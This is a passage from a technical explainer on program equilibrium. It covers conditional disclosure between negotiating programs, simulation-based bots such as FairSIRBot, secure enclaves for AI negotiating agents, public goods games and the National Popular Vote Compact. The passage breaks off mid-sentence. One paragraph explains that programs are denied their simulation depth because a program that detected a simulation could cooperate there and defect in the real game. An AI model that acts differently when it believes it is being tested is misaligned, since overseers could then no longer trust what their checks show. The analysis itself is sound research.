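DiGiovanni and Clifton use the division in the second row. With these numbers, country 1 would do better without disclosure, because this division makes it give a weak country 2 an extra 0.1. The division is still an equilibrium, because country 2's program can threaten to answer any other program with war, which would leave country 1 with an expected 0.5. In the third row, country 1 gains and country 2 loses nothing. The players still have the problem of choosing between equilibria, as they do when they have no secrets.

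### How much does the condition add?

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), a longer version of the paper, compares several kinds of disclosure. In each case, the players can also make conditional commitments, and the payoffs must be feasible and interim individually rational.

| What players can prove | Further requirement on equilibrium payoffs |
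|---|---|
| Nothing (Forges) | Incentive compatible |
| Their full type, unconditionally | Full unravelling, or incentive compatible |
| Any part of their type, unconditionally | Full unravelling, or incentive compatible for whatever stays private |
| Their full type, conditionally | None |

The commitments that Forges studied can't prevent war in the second row of the previous table, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and take 0.7 instead of 0.3. Unconditional disclosure makes that lie impossible, but it exposes the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton also compare their programs with the contracts of Peters and Szentes. Those contracts punish players who don't disclose, but they also reveal their own player's type to everyone. A deviator can use that information to soften the punishment, so the contracts support fewer outcomes than the programs do.

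Conditional disclosure can help even when there is no weak point to protect. Suppose two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm's value for the prize, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, each bids s²/2, and each expects a payoff of s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the higher value wins with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. This agreement requires proof of each firm's value, because otherwise the firm with the lower value would exaggerate. Under the agreement, each firm expects almost s², nearly twice as much as before.

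### A program that simulates instead of comparing text

The equilibrium program above cooperates only with its exact counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also describe a program that looks at what the others do. It extends ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent but sometimes cooperates outright so that the simulations end. Its name is *ε-grounded FairSIRBot*, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". Leaving out some special cases, the two-player version works like this:

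```
To choose an action:
    simulate the other program's disclosure decision
    if it doesn't disclose: punish
    with probability ε: play my part in the target
    otherwise: simulate its action
        if it plays its part in the target: play mine
        if not: punish

To decide whether to disclose:
    with probability ε: disclose
    otherwise: simulate its disclosure and its action
        disclose if it discloses and plays its part in the target
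```

Each simulation can start two more, so their number grows exponentially with depth. If they stopped independently, some might never stop. All simulations at the same depth therefore read the same random number, and they stop together once two successive numbers fall below ε. The programs have no access to their depth, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

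A special case handles a deviator whose program might run forever. On some random draws, FairSIRBot stops the other program's disclosure decision as soon as that decision tries to run another program, and treats this as a refusal to disclose. FairSIRBot therefore occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated.

If everyone submits this program, they always reach the target. A deviator can gain a little, because the program sometimes cooperates outright. If ū is the highest payoff in the game, the expected gain from deviating is at most

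δ = ū(1/(1 − ε)² − 1).

The programs therefore form a *δ-Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which no type of any player expects to gain more than δ by deviating. If ε is 10%, δ is about 23% of the highest payoff, and the simulations go about 110 levels deep on average. If ε is 1%, δ falls to about 2%, but the average depth rises to about 10,000. Simulation this deep is practical only if the programs store and reuse results.

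The bound limits a deviator's gain but not the other player's loss. FairSIRBot sometimes discloses its player's type to a deviator, and if that type reveals a weak point, even a small chance of disclosing it may be too high.

### Can an agent prove a fact about itself?

The folk theorem assumes that players can prove their private information. Inspectors can count a country's tanks, but a buyer may have no way to prove their reservation price, the most they would pay.

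Cryptography helps less than it may seem to. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes agents that first run a joint encrypted computation to check whether their price ranges overlap, without disclosing the ranges. This check raised the success rate by 8%. Each offer then carries a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the price is within the agent's private limits without disclosing them.

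These proofs show that an offer is consistent with the limits the owner entered, not that the limits are true. A seller with a cost of 0.4 can enter 0.5, and every proof will still be valid. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem applies to any bargaining procedure, encrypted or not, so encryption alone can't raise the expected gain above 9/64. Conditional disclosure needs facts that someone can check independently, such as an audited account or the contents of a program.

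An agent also has to prove that the code it shares is the code that controls it. The device-native agents exchange reports containing a digital fingerprint of their code and check the fingerprints against a public registry. But sharing code can disclose too much if private facts are mixed with the rules for using them, as they may be in a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two in separate modules. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the agreed actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

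Even a perfect box doesn't hide an agent's public behavior. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) points out that an agent's concessions and the timing of its replies can reveal its limits, even if it encrypts them well.

### Can an agent disclose only part of what it knows?

If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it wouldn't need conditional disclosure. A strong country would disclose its strength, unravelling would follow, and the countries would avoid war.

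Partial disclosure also helps when the buyer makes a final offer. A silent seller with a cost of 0.7 refuses the buyer's offer of 0.5. Suppose sellers with costs above 0.5 prove only that their costs are above 0.5. The buyer then maximises (1 − p)(p − 0.5) and offers 0.75, so the seller with a cost of 0.7 accepts and gains 0.05. Sellers with lower costs stay silent, and the buyer still offers them 0.5.

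But partial disclosure doesn't always work. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors camp somewhere on a mountain, and the higher they camp, the stronger they are. If the two sides fail to divide a disputed territory, the attacker lands troops as close to the warriors as it can, while the village wants them to land high up, far from its homes. The village can disclose any amount of information about where the warriors are. It discloses their position if they camp high, but stays silent if they camp low, because disclosure would bring the attackers closer to the village. The attacker then demands the whole territory, and the village fights. With the paper's numbers, this happens about 62% of the time, and in some of those cases both sides would have preferred a division.

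Giving language-model agents precise information, with no commitment about its use, can improve or worsen their bargaining outcomes. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running the same model bargained over a single good. Some learned only whether a profitable price existed, and others learned the exact cost and value. An equal division scored 1 and a failure to agree scored 0. With exact information, the average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol but fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders' values and costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures, as sellers asked for more than buyers would pay.

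### What if the talks fail after disclosure?

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibrium, talks can't fail after disclosure, because the programs are already committed. Real agents may need their owners' approval before a deal is final. In *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, Forges (2016) considers players who can still reject a contract after exchanging information. If country 1 could do this, it could inspect country 2's army, then reject the agreement and attack the weak point.

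Inventors have the same problem. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that both sides send AI agents into a *trusted execution environment*, hardware that shields a running program from outsiders and can prove which program it is running. The environment releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

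Suppose an idea is worth 1 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. Without protection, the inventor discloses nothing and gets 0.4, and the investor gets nothing. In the secure environment, the agents split the extra 0.6 equally, so the inventor gets 0.7 and the investor gets 0.3. If the secret is valuable enough that the hardware providers would gain by colluding to steal it, the inventor should disclose only part of the idea.

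Schlegel and Sun (2025) apply the same idea to war in *Conditional Recall*. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's forces, and the generals forget what they saw after negotiating. People can't forget on demand, but software in a secure environment could. However, researchers have broken into such environments by observing their timing and memory use.

Being able to forget can also benefit the player who forgets. In another of their examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer will pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, a customer who buys then will face a higher price on the second. Some customers therefore refuse a price they would otherwise accept, and the shop earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. If the shop can prove that it forgets, it charges 0.5 each day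 and earns an average of 0.5 in total.

Ordinary deletion is a poor substitute for a sealed environment. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, then deleted the messages that stated them and any notes made from those messages. Language models given the related records that remained still worked out 85–99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages, chosen by a language model, left 39–76% recoverable.

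Agents also have to recognise when disclosure is safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to describe an invention to a buyer and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The models averaged 0.30 when told there was no secure environment and 0.45 when told there was one. When a security check failed, all ten models disclosed less, and the average fell to 0.09. When the check passed, the average rose only to 0.47, and three models disclosed less than they had without the check.

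## How do conditional programs pay for a public good?

Most of the bargains so far have involved two players. Larger groups often have to pay for something, such as street lighting, that all members can use whether or not they helped pay. Economists call this a *public good*. Each member wants the good but would rather let the others pay. Conditional programs can remove this temptation, but with the simplest ones, cooperation collapses when one program has a fault. Programs that tolerate faults better can bring the temptation back.

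### The public goods game

In the *public goods game*, each of n players has one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a pool. The contributions are multiplied by r and divided equally among all n players. With five players and r = 3, each contributed unit returns 3/5 = 0.6 to every player. If k players contribute, each contributor gets 0.6k and everyone else gets 1 + 0.6k.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each other player gets | Group total |
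|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | – | 15 |

A player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back only 0.6, so keeping the 1 leaves that player 0.4 better off whatever the others do. In ordinary play, none of the five players contributes and each gets 1, which is also the minimax payoff. The folk theorem allows any number of contributors except one, because a lone contributor would get only 0.6. The outcome is efficient only with four or five contributors, because with three, all five players would be better off if everyone contributed.

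### Unanimity

The simplest conditional program for this game extends the text-comparing program to five players:

```
if all four other programs have the same text as mine: contribute
otherwise: keep
```

If all five players submit this program, everyone contributes and gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other four keep their units, so the deviator gets at most 1 instead of the 3.4 a lone free rider would get if the others still contributed. Everyone submitting the program is therefore a program equilibrium.

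A program can instead be written to contribute if it proves that the other four will contribute, which works even when the programs are worded differently. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, five such programs all contribute if their proof-search budgets are large enough. But each program has to check four others, which takes more work than checking one.

Both versions stop working if a single program is faulty. If each of 100 programs has an independent 1% chance of a fault, all of them work only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require a fault rate of about 0.1%. Faults don't give anyone a reason to submit a different program, because no other program earns more than 1 against unanimity. But the group loses the whole benefit almost two-thirds of the time, usually because of one or two mistakes.

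### Thresholds

A *threshold program* is more forgiving. It counts the programs of its own type, including itself, and contributes if there are at least m of them.

Suppose m is 4 and all five players submit this program. Everyone gets 3, and the group can tolerate one fault. But a player who submits "always keep" instead gets 3.4, because the other four still reach the threshold. Those four then get 2.4 each, and none of them gains by switching too, because only three threshold programs would remain and everyone would get 1. The fifth player doesn't gain by switching back either, since that would reduce their payoff from 3.4 to 3.

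A group of exactly m participants, where m is the threshold for contributing, is stable if each gets back at least the 1 they contribute, which requires rm/n ≥ 1. With five players and r = 3, the threshold can be 2, 3, 4 or 5. A group larger than m is not stable, because any participant could leave and gain 0.4. If there are m − 1 participants, an outsider gains by joining. If there are fewer, nobody can reach the threshold by joining alone, so the group can also get stuck with no contributions.

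The players also have to settle who stays out. With a threshold of 4, each of the five would like to be the free rider, but if two or more stay out, everyone gets 1. If the players choose independently and all join with the same probability, that probability is 14/15 in equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff is then about 2.82, and the group misses the threshold about 4% of the time.

### Why tolerance invites free riding

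A threshold program that tolerates one fault also tolerates one free rider, because it can't tell them apart. Whether free riding pays depends on how common real faults are. Suppose each program fails with probability f, in which case it keeps its unit. A player who free rides on four threshold-4 programs gains 0.4 if all four are sound. If exactly one fails, the free rider gets 1, but by contributing could have completed a group of four and got 2.4. Free riding therefore pays when

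0.4(1 − f)⁴ > 1.4 × 4f(1 − f)³,

which simplifies to f < 1/15. If faults are rarer than that, the spare place is worth taking. If they are more common, the group needs it, and nobody gains by free riding.

The problem is larger with 100 players. Suppose their programs contribute as long as at least 95 are sound, and r is still 3. If everyone takes part and each program has a 1% chance of a fault, the group reaches the threshold more than 99.9% of the time. A player who leaves keeps their one unit and loses only the 0.03 it would have returned to them, so they gain 0.97 if the others still contribute, which they almost certainly will.

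As players leave, the margin for faults shrinks. When 97 participants remain, one who leaves has a 75% chance of saving 0.97 and an 18% chance of losing 1.85 by making the group miss the threshold, so she still gains on average. When 96 remain, the chances are 38% and 37%, and she would lose on average by leaving. The group therefore settles at 96 participants and succeeds only 75% of the time.

One compromise is to adapt the earlier rule of accepting unfair offers with some probability. In the five-player game, suppose that if exactly one program is missing or faulty, the other four each contribute with probability q. A free rider's expected payoff is then 1 + 2.4q, which is less than the 3 it would get by contributing as long as q is below 5/6. If q is just below 5/6 and a program fails by accident, the other four expect about 2.17 each, instead of the 1 they would get if none of them contributed.

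With 100 players, the probability of contributing would have to fall by about a third for each missing or faulty program. At a fault rate of 1%, working programs would then contribute about 72% of the time, compared with 37% under a unanimity rule. No player would gain by free riding.

### Choosing whether to take part

So far, the players have fixed their conditions before finding out who else is taking part. The result changes if people first decide whether to join and then agree on what to do. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make voluntary agreements, and enforce them at no cost, will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary agreement includes the decision to join, because nobody has to join the negotiations and only those who do can bargain.

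In the five-player game, any group of two or more gains by agreeing to contribute. If all five join, they get 3 each. But if one stays out, the other four will still agree to contribute, because 2.4 each is better than the 1 each they would get if nobody contributed, and the one who stayed out gets 3.4. With four members, one who leaves gets 2.8 instead of 2.4, and with three, one who leaves gets 2.2 instead of 1.8. Only a group of two is stable, because neither member can leave without ending the agreement. The total payoff is then 9, compared with 15 if all five contribute.

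The unanimity program prevents free riding because its owner can't change it after learning who has joined. If one player stays out, the other four would still like to contribute, but their programs contribute nothing. Allowing the programs to renegotiate would remove this threat. Everyone, including the free rider, is better off with four contributions than with none, so programs that automatically switched to four would give each player a reason to stay out.

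In Dixit and Olson's public goods model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but very small transaction costs destroy the efficient equilibrium. They also outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency. In the program game, if everyone expected unanimity, a small cost of writing a program would not upset it, since 3 minus a small cost is still far more than 1. But the cost would make the bad equilibrium harder to leave, because if nobody else is going to submit a conditional program, submitting one doesn't change the result, and any cost is a reason not to.

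In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) studied contract negotiations with compulsory and with voluntary participation. With two players, every equilibrium that meets their consistency condition is efficient in both cases. With more than two players and voluntary participation, there are situations in which every such equilibrium is inefficient. This is because a player can free ride only if the others make an agreement without them, which takes at least two other players.

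Excluding people who haven't paid doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, studied *club goods*, whose owners can keep others from using them. Some people may still gain by staying out until the others have paid for the good, then negotiating access.

Suppose three neighbours each value a swimming pool at 4, and it costs 9 to build. If all three share the cost, each gains 1. If one stays out, the other two can still build the pool and sell access for 2, half of what it is worth to the third. The builders then gain 0.5 each and the third neighbour gains 2. The pool still gets built here, but Ellingsen and Paltseva give other examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient, even though property rights are clear and there are no transaction costs.

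### What if several players deviate together?

A program equilibrium only guarantees that no player gains by deviating alone. Unanimity in the public goods game is also a *strong equilibrium*, which means that no group can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. If several players leave together, everyone else stops contributing, so the only contributions left are the leavers' own. Four leavers who all contribute get 2.4 each, and if one of them keeps their unit instead, that player gets 2.8. Both are less than the 3 each player gets when everyone contributes. All five players can't all gain by deviating together either, because the original outcome is efficient.

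Tennenholtz's n-player program punishes only the first mismatch it finds. This flaw is harmless here because everyone else punishes any deviator by keeping their units, which also punishes a second deviator.

Many other program equilibria fail this test. Suppose that under the agreed programs only players 1 and 2 contribute, and they stop contributing if any player's program doesn't match. Players 1 and 2 get 1.2 each, the others get 2.2, and nobody gains by deviating alone. But players 1 to 4 could all switch to programs that contribute if all four have switched. Each would then get at least 2.4, whatever player 5 did. The same joint deviation defeats any arrangement that gives four players less than 2.4 each, even though the folk theorem permits payoffs as low as 1.

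*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) shows that joint deviations can also move a group out of a poor equilibrium. In the conditional mechanism, each player offers to contribute if at least k others do. Suppose three players make this offer with k = 2 and the other two refuse to contribute. The three contributors get 1.8 each and the two outsiders get 2.8 each. An outsider who joined alone would get only 2.4. But if both outsiders offer to contribute on condition that the other four do, all five contribute and everyone gets 3.

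An outsider can make this offer without waiting for the other, because if only one of them makes it, the condition fails and nothing changes. The new arrangement is also stable. If one of the two outsiders who joined withdraws, the other's condition fails, and the payoff of the one who withdrew drops from 3 to 2.8. If one of the original three withdraws, nobody's condition holds and everyone gets 1.

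### Experiments with conditional offers

Reischmann tested this mechanism on people. Each offer works like a small conditional program, and a computer uses the offers to work out who contributes. Several outcomes may satisfy all the offers. For example, if each of five players offers to contribute when the other four do, the offers are consistent with everyone contributing and with nobody contributing. The computer picks the outcome with the most contributors. DUPOC resolves the same ambiguity with Löb's theorem.

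To find that outcome, the computer finds the largest number K such that at least K players require fewer than K others. The players who require fewer than K others then contribute. If the five offers require 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5 others, K is 3 and the first three players contribute. A player who requires 5 others never contributes, because a group of five has only four others.

The experiment used the same game as above, with each unit replaced by 10 points. At Heidelberg University, 195 people, mostly students, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Each group used either the conditional mechanism or ordinary voluntary giving, in which each person simply contributes or doesn't.

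| | Voluntary giving | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits equally, and knows it | 7 groups | 8 groups |
| Each person has a 20% chance of not benefiting, and only they know | 12 groups | 12 groups |

Equilibrium analysis predicts little here. With conditional offers, any outcome is a Nash equilibrium if it leaves nobody worse off than if no one contributed. In the version where everyone benefits, this means zero, two, three, four or five contributors. Reischmann therefore used a model of how people adjust their offers from round to round. In this model, players make only changes that satisfy two conditions:

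- Given the others' last offers, the change doesn't lower the player's payoff.
- Whatever the others offer next, the change can't leave the player contributing and worse off than they are now.

The second condition rules out offers that others could exploit. Suppose four players each contribute on the condition that three others do, and each gets 2.4. If one of them lowered their requirement to two, that player might end up contributing with only two others and getting 1.8, so the model excludes that change. It allows two outsiders to make the conditional offers described above, so a group with only three contributors isn't stable. The only stable outcomes have four or five contributors, and these are also the efficient outcomes.

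Groups with conditional offers contributed significantly more than groups with voluntary giving, both when everyone benefited and when some people might not benefit. The difference appeared mainly in the last ten rounds. In most experiments with voluntary giving, people contribute about 40–60% of the efficient amount in the first round and less as the game goes on. One explanation is that many people are willing to contribute only if others do, and stop when they see others free riding. A conditional offer lets them act on this preference without first losing money to a free rider.

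*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports that all the stable outcomes in the experiment fit the model's prediction. This is good evidence that people can use simple conditional commitments, but the model still allows one free rider in five. The groups also played together for 20 rounds, with a computer enforcing every offer, whereas people who submit one program for a single encounter cannot adjust it. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the theory to a much broader class of games, including ones where players choose how much to contribute and in what form.

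Earlier experiments suggest that strict unanimity works less well with people than in theory. Reischmann describes studies by Smith from 1979 and 1980 in which a group contributed nothing unless every member accepted the proposed outcome. An auction-based method produced more of the public good than free riding would have, but its advantage over simpler methods was not significant once Smith counted the rounds in which someone refused. In a 1988 study by Banks and colleagues, a unanimity rule seemed to lower contributions overall. Voting on a finished proposal differs from running a program that checks other programs, but in both cases one refusal can stop everyone from contributing.

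In a laboratory and a field experiment by Rondeau and colleagues, people were willing to contribute more when the group had to reach a funding threshold than under voluntary giving without one. But if the organisers set the threshold too high, the group may get nothing, even when its contributions could have paid for something smaller.

### A threshold written into law

The National Popular Vote Compact, described in the first section, is a threshold program for American states, set at 270 electoral votes. *Is this the end of the Electoral College?* (Kaback, 2026) put the members' total at 222 on 4 December 2026.

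The November 2026 elections made the threshold easier to reach. The compact's current members are all Democratic states, and Democrats won full control of state government in Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. These five states have 61 electoral votes, according to National Popular Vote (2026), the group that campaigns for the compact. To reach 270 through them, the compact would need both Pennsylvania, with 19 votes, and Michigan, with 15, plus at least two of the other three.

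Democratic control does not guarantee that a state will join. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Democrats have gained control in more states* that the governors of Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have expressed support or interest, while Arizona's governor declined to take a position. In 2019, Nevada's Democratic governor vetoed a bill to join because he thought a national vote would reduce the influence of smaller states.

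Nevada's objection differs from free riding. A free rider in the public goods game wants the others to reach the threshold without them, whereas a state that values its influence under the present system has to stop the compact from reaching 270 electors. Once the compact's members control that majority, the remaining states' electors can't change the result, so a state keeps no influence by staying out. The compact therefore has little trouble with free riders, but it needs enough states that want a national vote.

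The agreement's text also deals with two weaknesses of simple programs. *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (2011), as published in the Vermont Statutes Online, counts a state towards the threshold if it has enacted the agreement "in substantially the same form". A misprint in one state's law therefore wouldn't exclude that state, although someone may have to judge how much difference is too much.

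The second provision limits when a state can withdraw. If a state withdraws in the last six months of a president's term, the withdrawal takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Without this rule, a state could wait for the election result and then leave if it disliked the winner.

A state could still break the agreement without withdrawing. Olson (2026), in *The "Compact" To Bypass The Electoral College Is Too Clever By Half*, asks what would happen if a state's leaders refused to appoint electors for a candidate their own voters had rejected. It is also unclear whether the compact needs Congress's consent, and which count of the national vote would be final, since the text doesn't set up a body to tally it. The courts might have only a few weeks before the inauguration to resolve such disputes.

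## How can a program check many others at once?

The unanimity and threshold programs in the previous section must check every other member's program. Comparing texts is brittle, so a program can instead check how the others behave, either by running them or by proving what they will do. Researchers first developed both methods for two players, and simulation in particular runs into new problems with more players.

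### From one opponent to several

ε-grounded FairBot, described earlier, cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the action. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooperating outright corresponds to the first round, and each simulation adds another. When two copies meet, they run (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 99 if ε is 1%.

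With n players, the obvious extension is to run all n − 1 other programs and cooperate only if they all do. Each run then starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) more on average. With three players and an ε of 10%, that is 1.8, so new simulations start faster than old ones finish. Let h be the probability that a run ever finishes. It finishes if it cooperates outright, or if it starts two simulations and both finish:

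h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that the probability that the programs finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is less than 1 whenever ε is below one half. If ε is 10%, the programs finish only one time in nine.

The programs of n players are certain to finish only if ε is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 3/4 in the five-player public goods game. A player who always keeps their unit in that game expects 1 + 2.4ε. If ε is below 5/6, this is less than the 3 they would get by contributing, so an ε of 0.8 meets both conditions. With 100 players, ε would have to be about 99%. The programs would then almost always contribute without looking, and players would gain by free riding.

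The same problem can arise with only two players if a program has to check more than one thing. Filan, who interviewed Oesterheld for the AXRP podcast, gives the example of "win-stay, lose-switch", a strategy for repeated games in which a player repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. A program using this strategy would have to simulate both itself and its opponent.

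One remedy is to simulate a single other player, chosen at random. Suppose one of the five players always keeps their unit, and each of the others keeps theirs with probability p. Each of those four looks at someone with probability 1 − ε, and finds the free rider a quarter of the time and another of the four otherwise. So

p = (1 − ε)(¼ + ¾p), which gives p = (1 − ε)/(1 + 3ε).

If ε is 1%, p is about 96%, and the free rider's expected payoff is only about 1.09. Cooper and colleagues use this method in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where it sustains cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. It works because the players punish a defector by defecting too, which hurts everyone, so they don't need to know who started. But the method tolerates faults no better than unanimity does, because one faulty program stops nearly everyone from contributing.

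### Whom should the program punish?

Some punishments have to target the right player. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on payoffs, or punish player 2 or player 3 by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other.

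| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 6, 6, 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 11, 3 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 8, 6 |
| Punishes 2 | Defects | Defects | 0, 5, 11 |
| Punishes 3 | Defects | Defects | 0, 11, 5 |

Defecting is unprofitable for player 2 only if player 3 defects in return and player 1 punishes player 2. Player 2 then gets 5 instead of 6.

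Suppose player 1's program simulates one of the others at random and sees player 3 defect. Player 3 may have defected first, or may have simulated player 2 and responded to player 2's defection. Player 1 can't tell which, and punishing player 3 by mistake would raise player 2's payoff to 11. If player 1 simulates each of them half the time and punishes whoever it sees defecting, the two punishments cancel out. Player 2 then gets about 8 on average, so it does better by defecting.

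Looking at player 2 more often doesn't solve this. Player 1 can deter player 2 only if its probability of looking at player 2 minus its probability of looking at player 3 is at least two-thirds. Deterring player 3 requires the reverse, so it can't deter both. Punishing whichever player it *doesn't* see defecting fails for a similar reason.

### Giving every simulation the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that all the programs can read. They call their program a *correlated εGroundedπBot*, where π stands for the player's policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what everyone did in earlier rounds. It works like this:

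1. Count the numbers on the list before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is zero, play the policy's opening action.
3. Otherwise, reconstruct T earlier rounds. For each one, run every player's program, including this one, on a copy of the list with some numbers removed from the front.
4. Put the resulting actions in order, from the earliest round to the latest.
5. Apply the policy to this history and play the action it gives.

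Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3. To reconstruct round 1, the program removes all three, and the simulated programs receive a list that starts with 0.04, so they play their opening actions. The list starts with 0.81 for round 2 and with 0.35 for round 3. The real action is the one played in round 4.

Each simulation works through a shorter list than the program that started it, and they all stop at the same number, 0.04, so the process finishes with probability 1. A simulated program has no access to the numbers that have been removed, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

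The history also shows who defected first. In the example above, player 1 punishes the first defector, while players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects and then always defect. If player 2 defects in round 2 and player 3 in round 3, player 1 punishes player 2. If player 2 always defects, it gets 11 when T is zero, which happens with probability ε, and 5 otherwise. Its average payoff is 5 + 6ε, which is less than 6 if ε is below 1/6.

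The programs behave as though they were playing a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove their folk theorem for any number of players. If joint randomisation can produce a set of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than their minimax payoff, these programs can sustain those payoffs in equilibrium when ε is small enough.

Each program must avoid repeating work. With three players, a program with a count of T would start 4ᵀ − 1 simulations if it ran each one afresh. That is 63 when T is 3, and more than 260,000 when T is 9, its average when ε is 10%. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only three per round, or 27 when T is 9.

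### How much must the players agree on?

The folk theorem requires all the players to use the same list and the same ε. Filan objects that there are many public sources of random numbers and many ways to use them. Oesterheld accepts that this is a drawback, but says that small differences don't make the method fail. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, although the link to repeated games no longer holds exactly. If they read different lists, they have no shared randomness, which is the harder situation described in the next part.

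The programs also have to discourage private randomness. If a player's program tosses its own coin, a simulation can't reveal how the coin will land in the real game. The programs therefore mark an action as hidden if it depended on private random numbers, and the policies can punish hidden actions as they would a defection. Oesterheld gives the example of a thief who randomly picks which of 20 things to steal, when the only defence is to guard the right one.

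Private randomness is sometimes harmless or useful. For example, a player who had to choose a password using the public list would reveal it to everyone. The other players could promise to punish anyone who used the password, but letting the player choose it privately might be simpler.

### What if there is no shared list?

Without shared randomness, each program uses its own list for its simulations. Two players checking the same third player may therefore see different histories. One may see a defection and punish it, while the other sees everyone cooperating and keeps cooperating.

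Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates do so, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. If only one does, a defector still takes 14. The other two pirates must therefore hire the lawyer together to stop a defector. They can do this with a shared list because they see the same history, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

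Suppose each pirate has their own list, and pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a number that is the same in every simulation that a given program runs. Each of the other pirates therefore sees pirate 1 defect in either all of their simulated rounds or none, and sees a defection at most 3/4 of the time. Pirates 2 and 3 see defections independently of each other, so they both hire the lawyer at most 9/16 of the time.

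| | Pirate 1 cooperates (1/4) | Pirate 1 defects (3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both others hire the lawyer (9/16) | 9 | 9 |
| They don't both hire the lawyer (7/16) | 10 | 14 |

Pirate 1 expects 10.75, which is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still expects about 10.66.

This limits what the programs can enforce in general. When a player deviates with probability q, the others may each notice independently, with probability at most q. An outcome is therefore an equilibrium only if the resulting punishments make every deviation unprofitable.

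### When uncoordinated punishment is enough

Punishers don't need to coordinate if a game's payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The amount one punisher takes away then doesn't depend on what the others do. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness. It covers outcomes that the players can reach by randomising independently and that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

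The game in which player 1 punishes a defector is of this kind. If player 2 defects with probability q, player 2 gains 5q on average. Players 1 and 3 each notice with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each then costs player 2 3. The net gain is at most

5q − 6q(1 − ε),

which is negative if ε is below 1/6, as it was with the shared list.

The public goods game is also additively separable, because each contributed unit returns the same amount to everyone regardless of the other contributions, so the programs can sustain full contribution without a shared list. But if a group gets nothing until it reaches a minimum number of contributions, as with a bridge that is useless until finished, the value of one contribution depends on the others and the theorem does not apply.

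### Can cleverer simulation do better?

A program can sometimes improve on this method by running another program several times. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. In Cooper and colleagues' solution, player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, with different random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return $4.

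If player 2's program is instead greedy with probability g, player 2's expected payoff is

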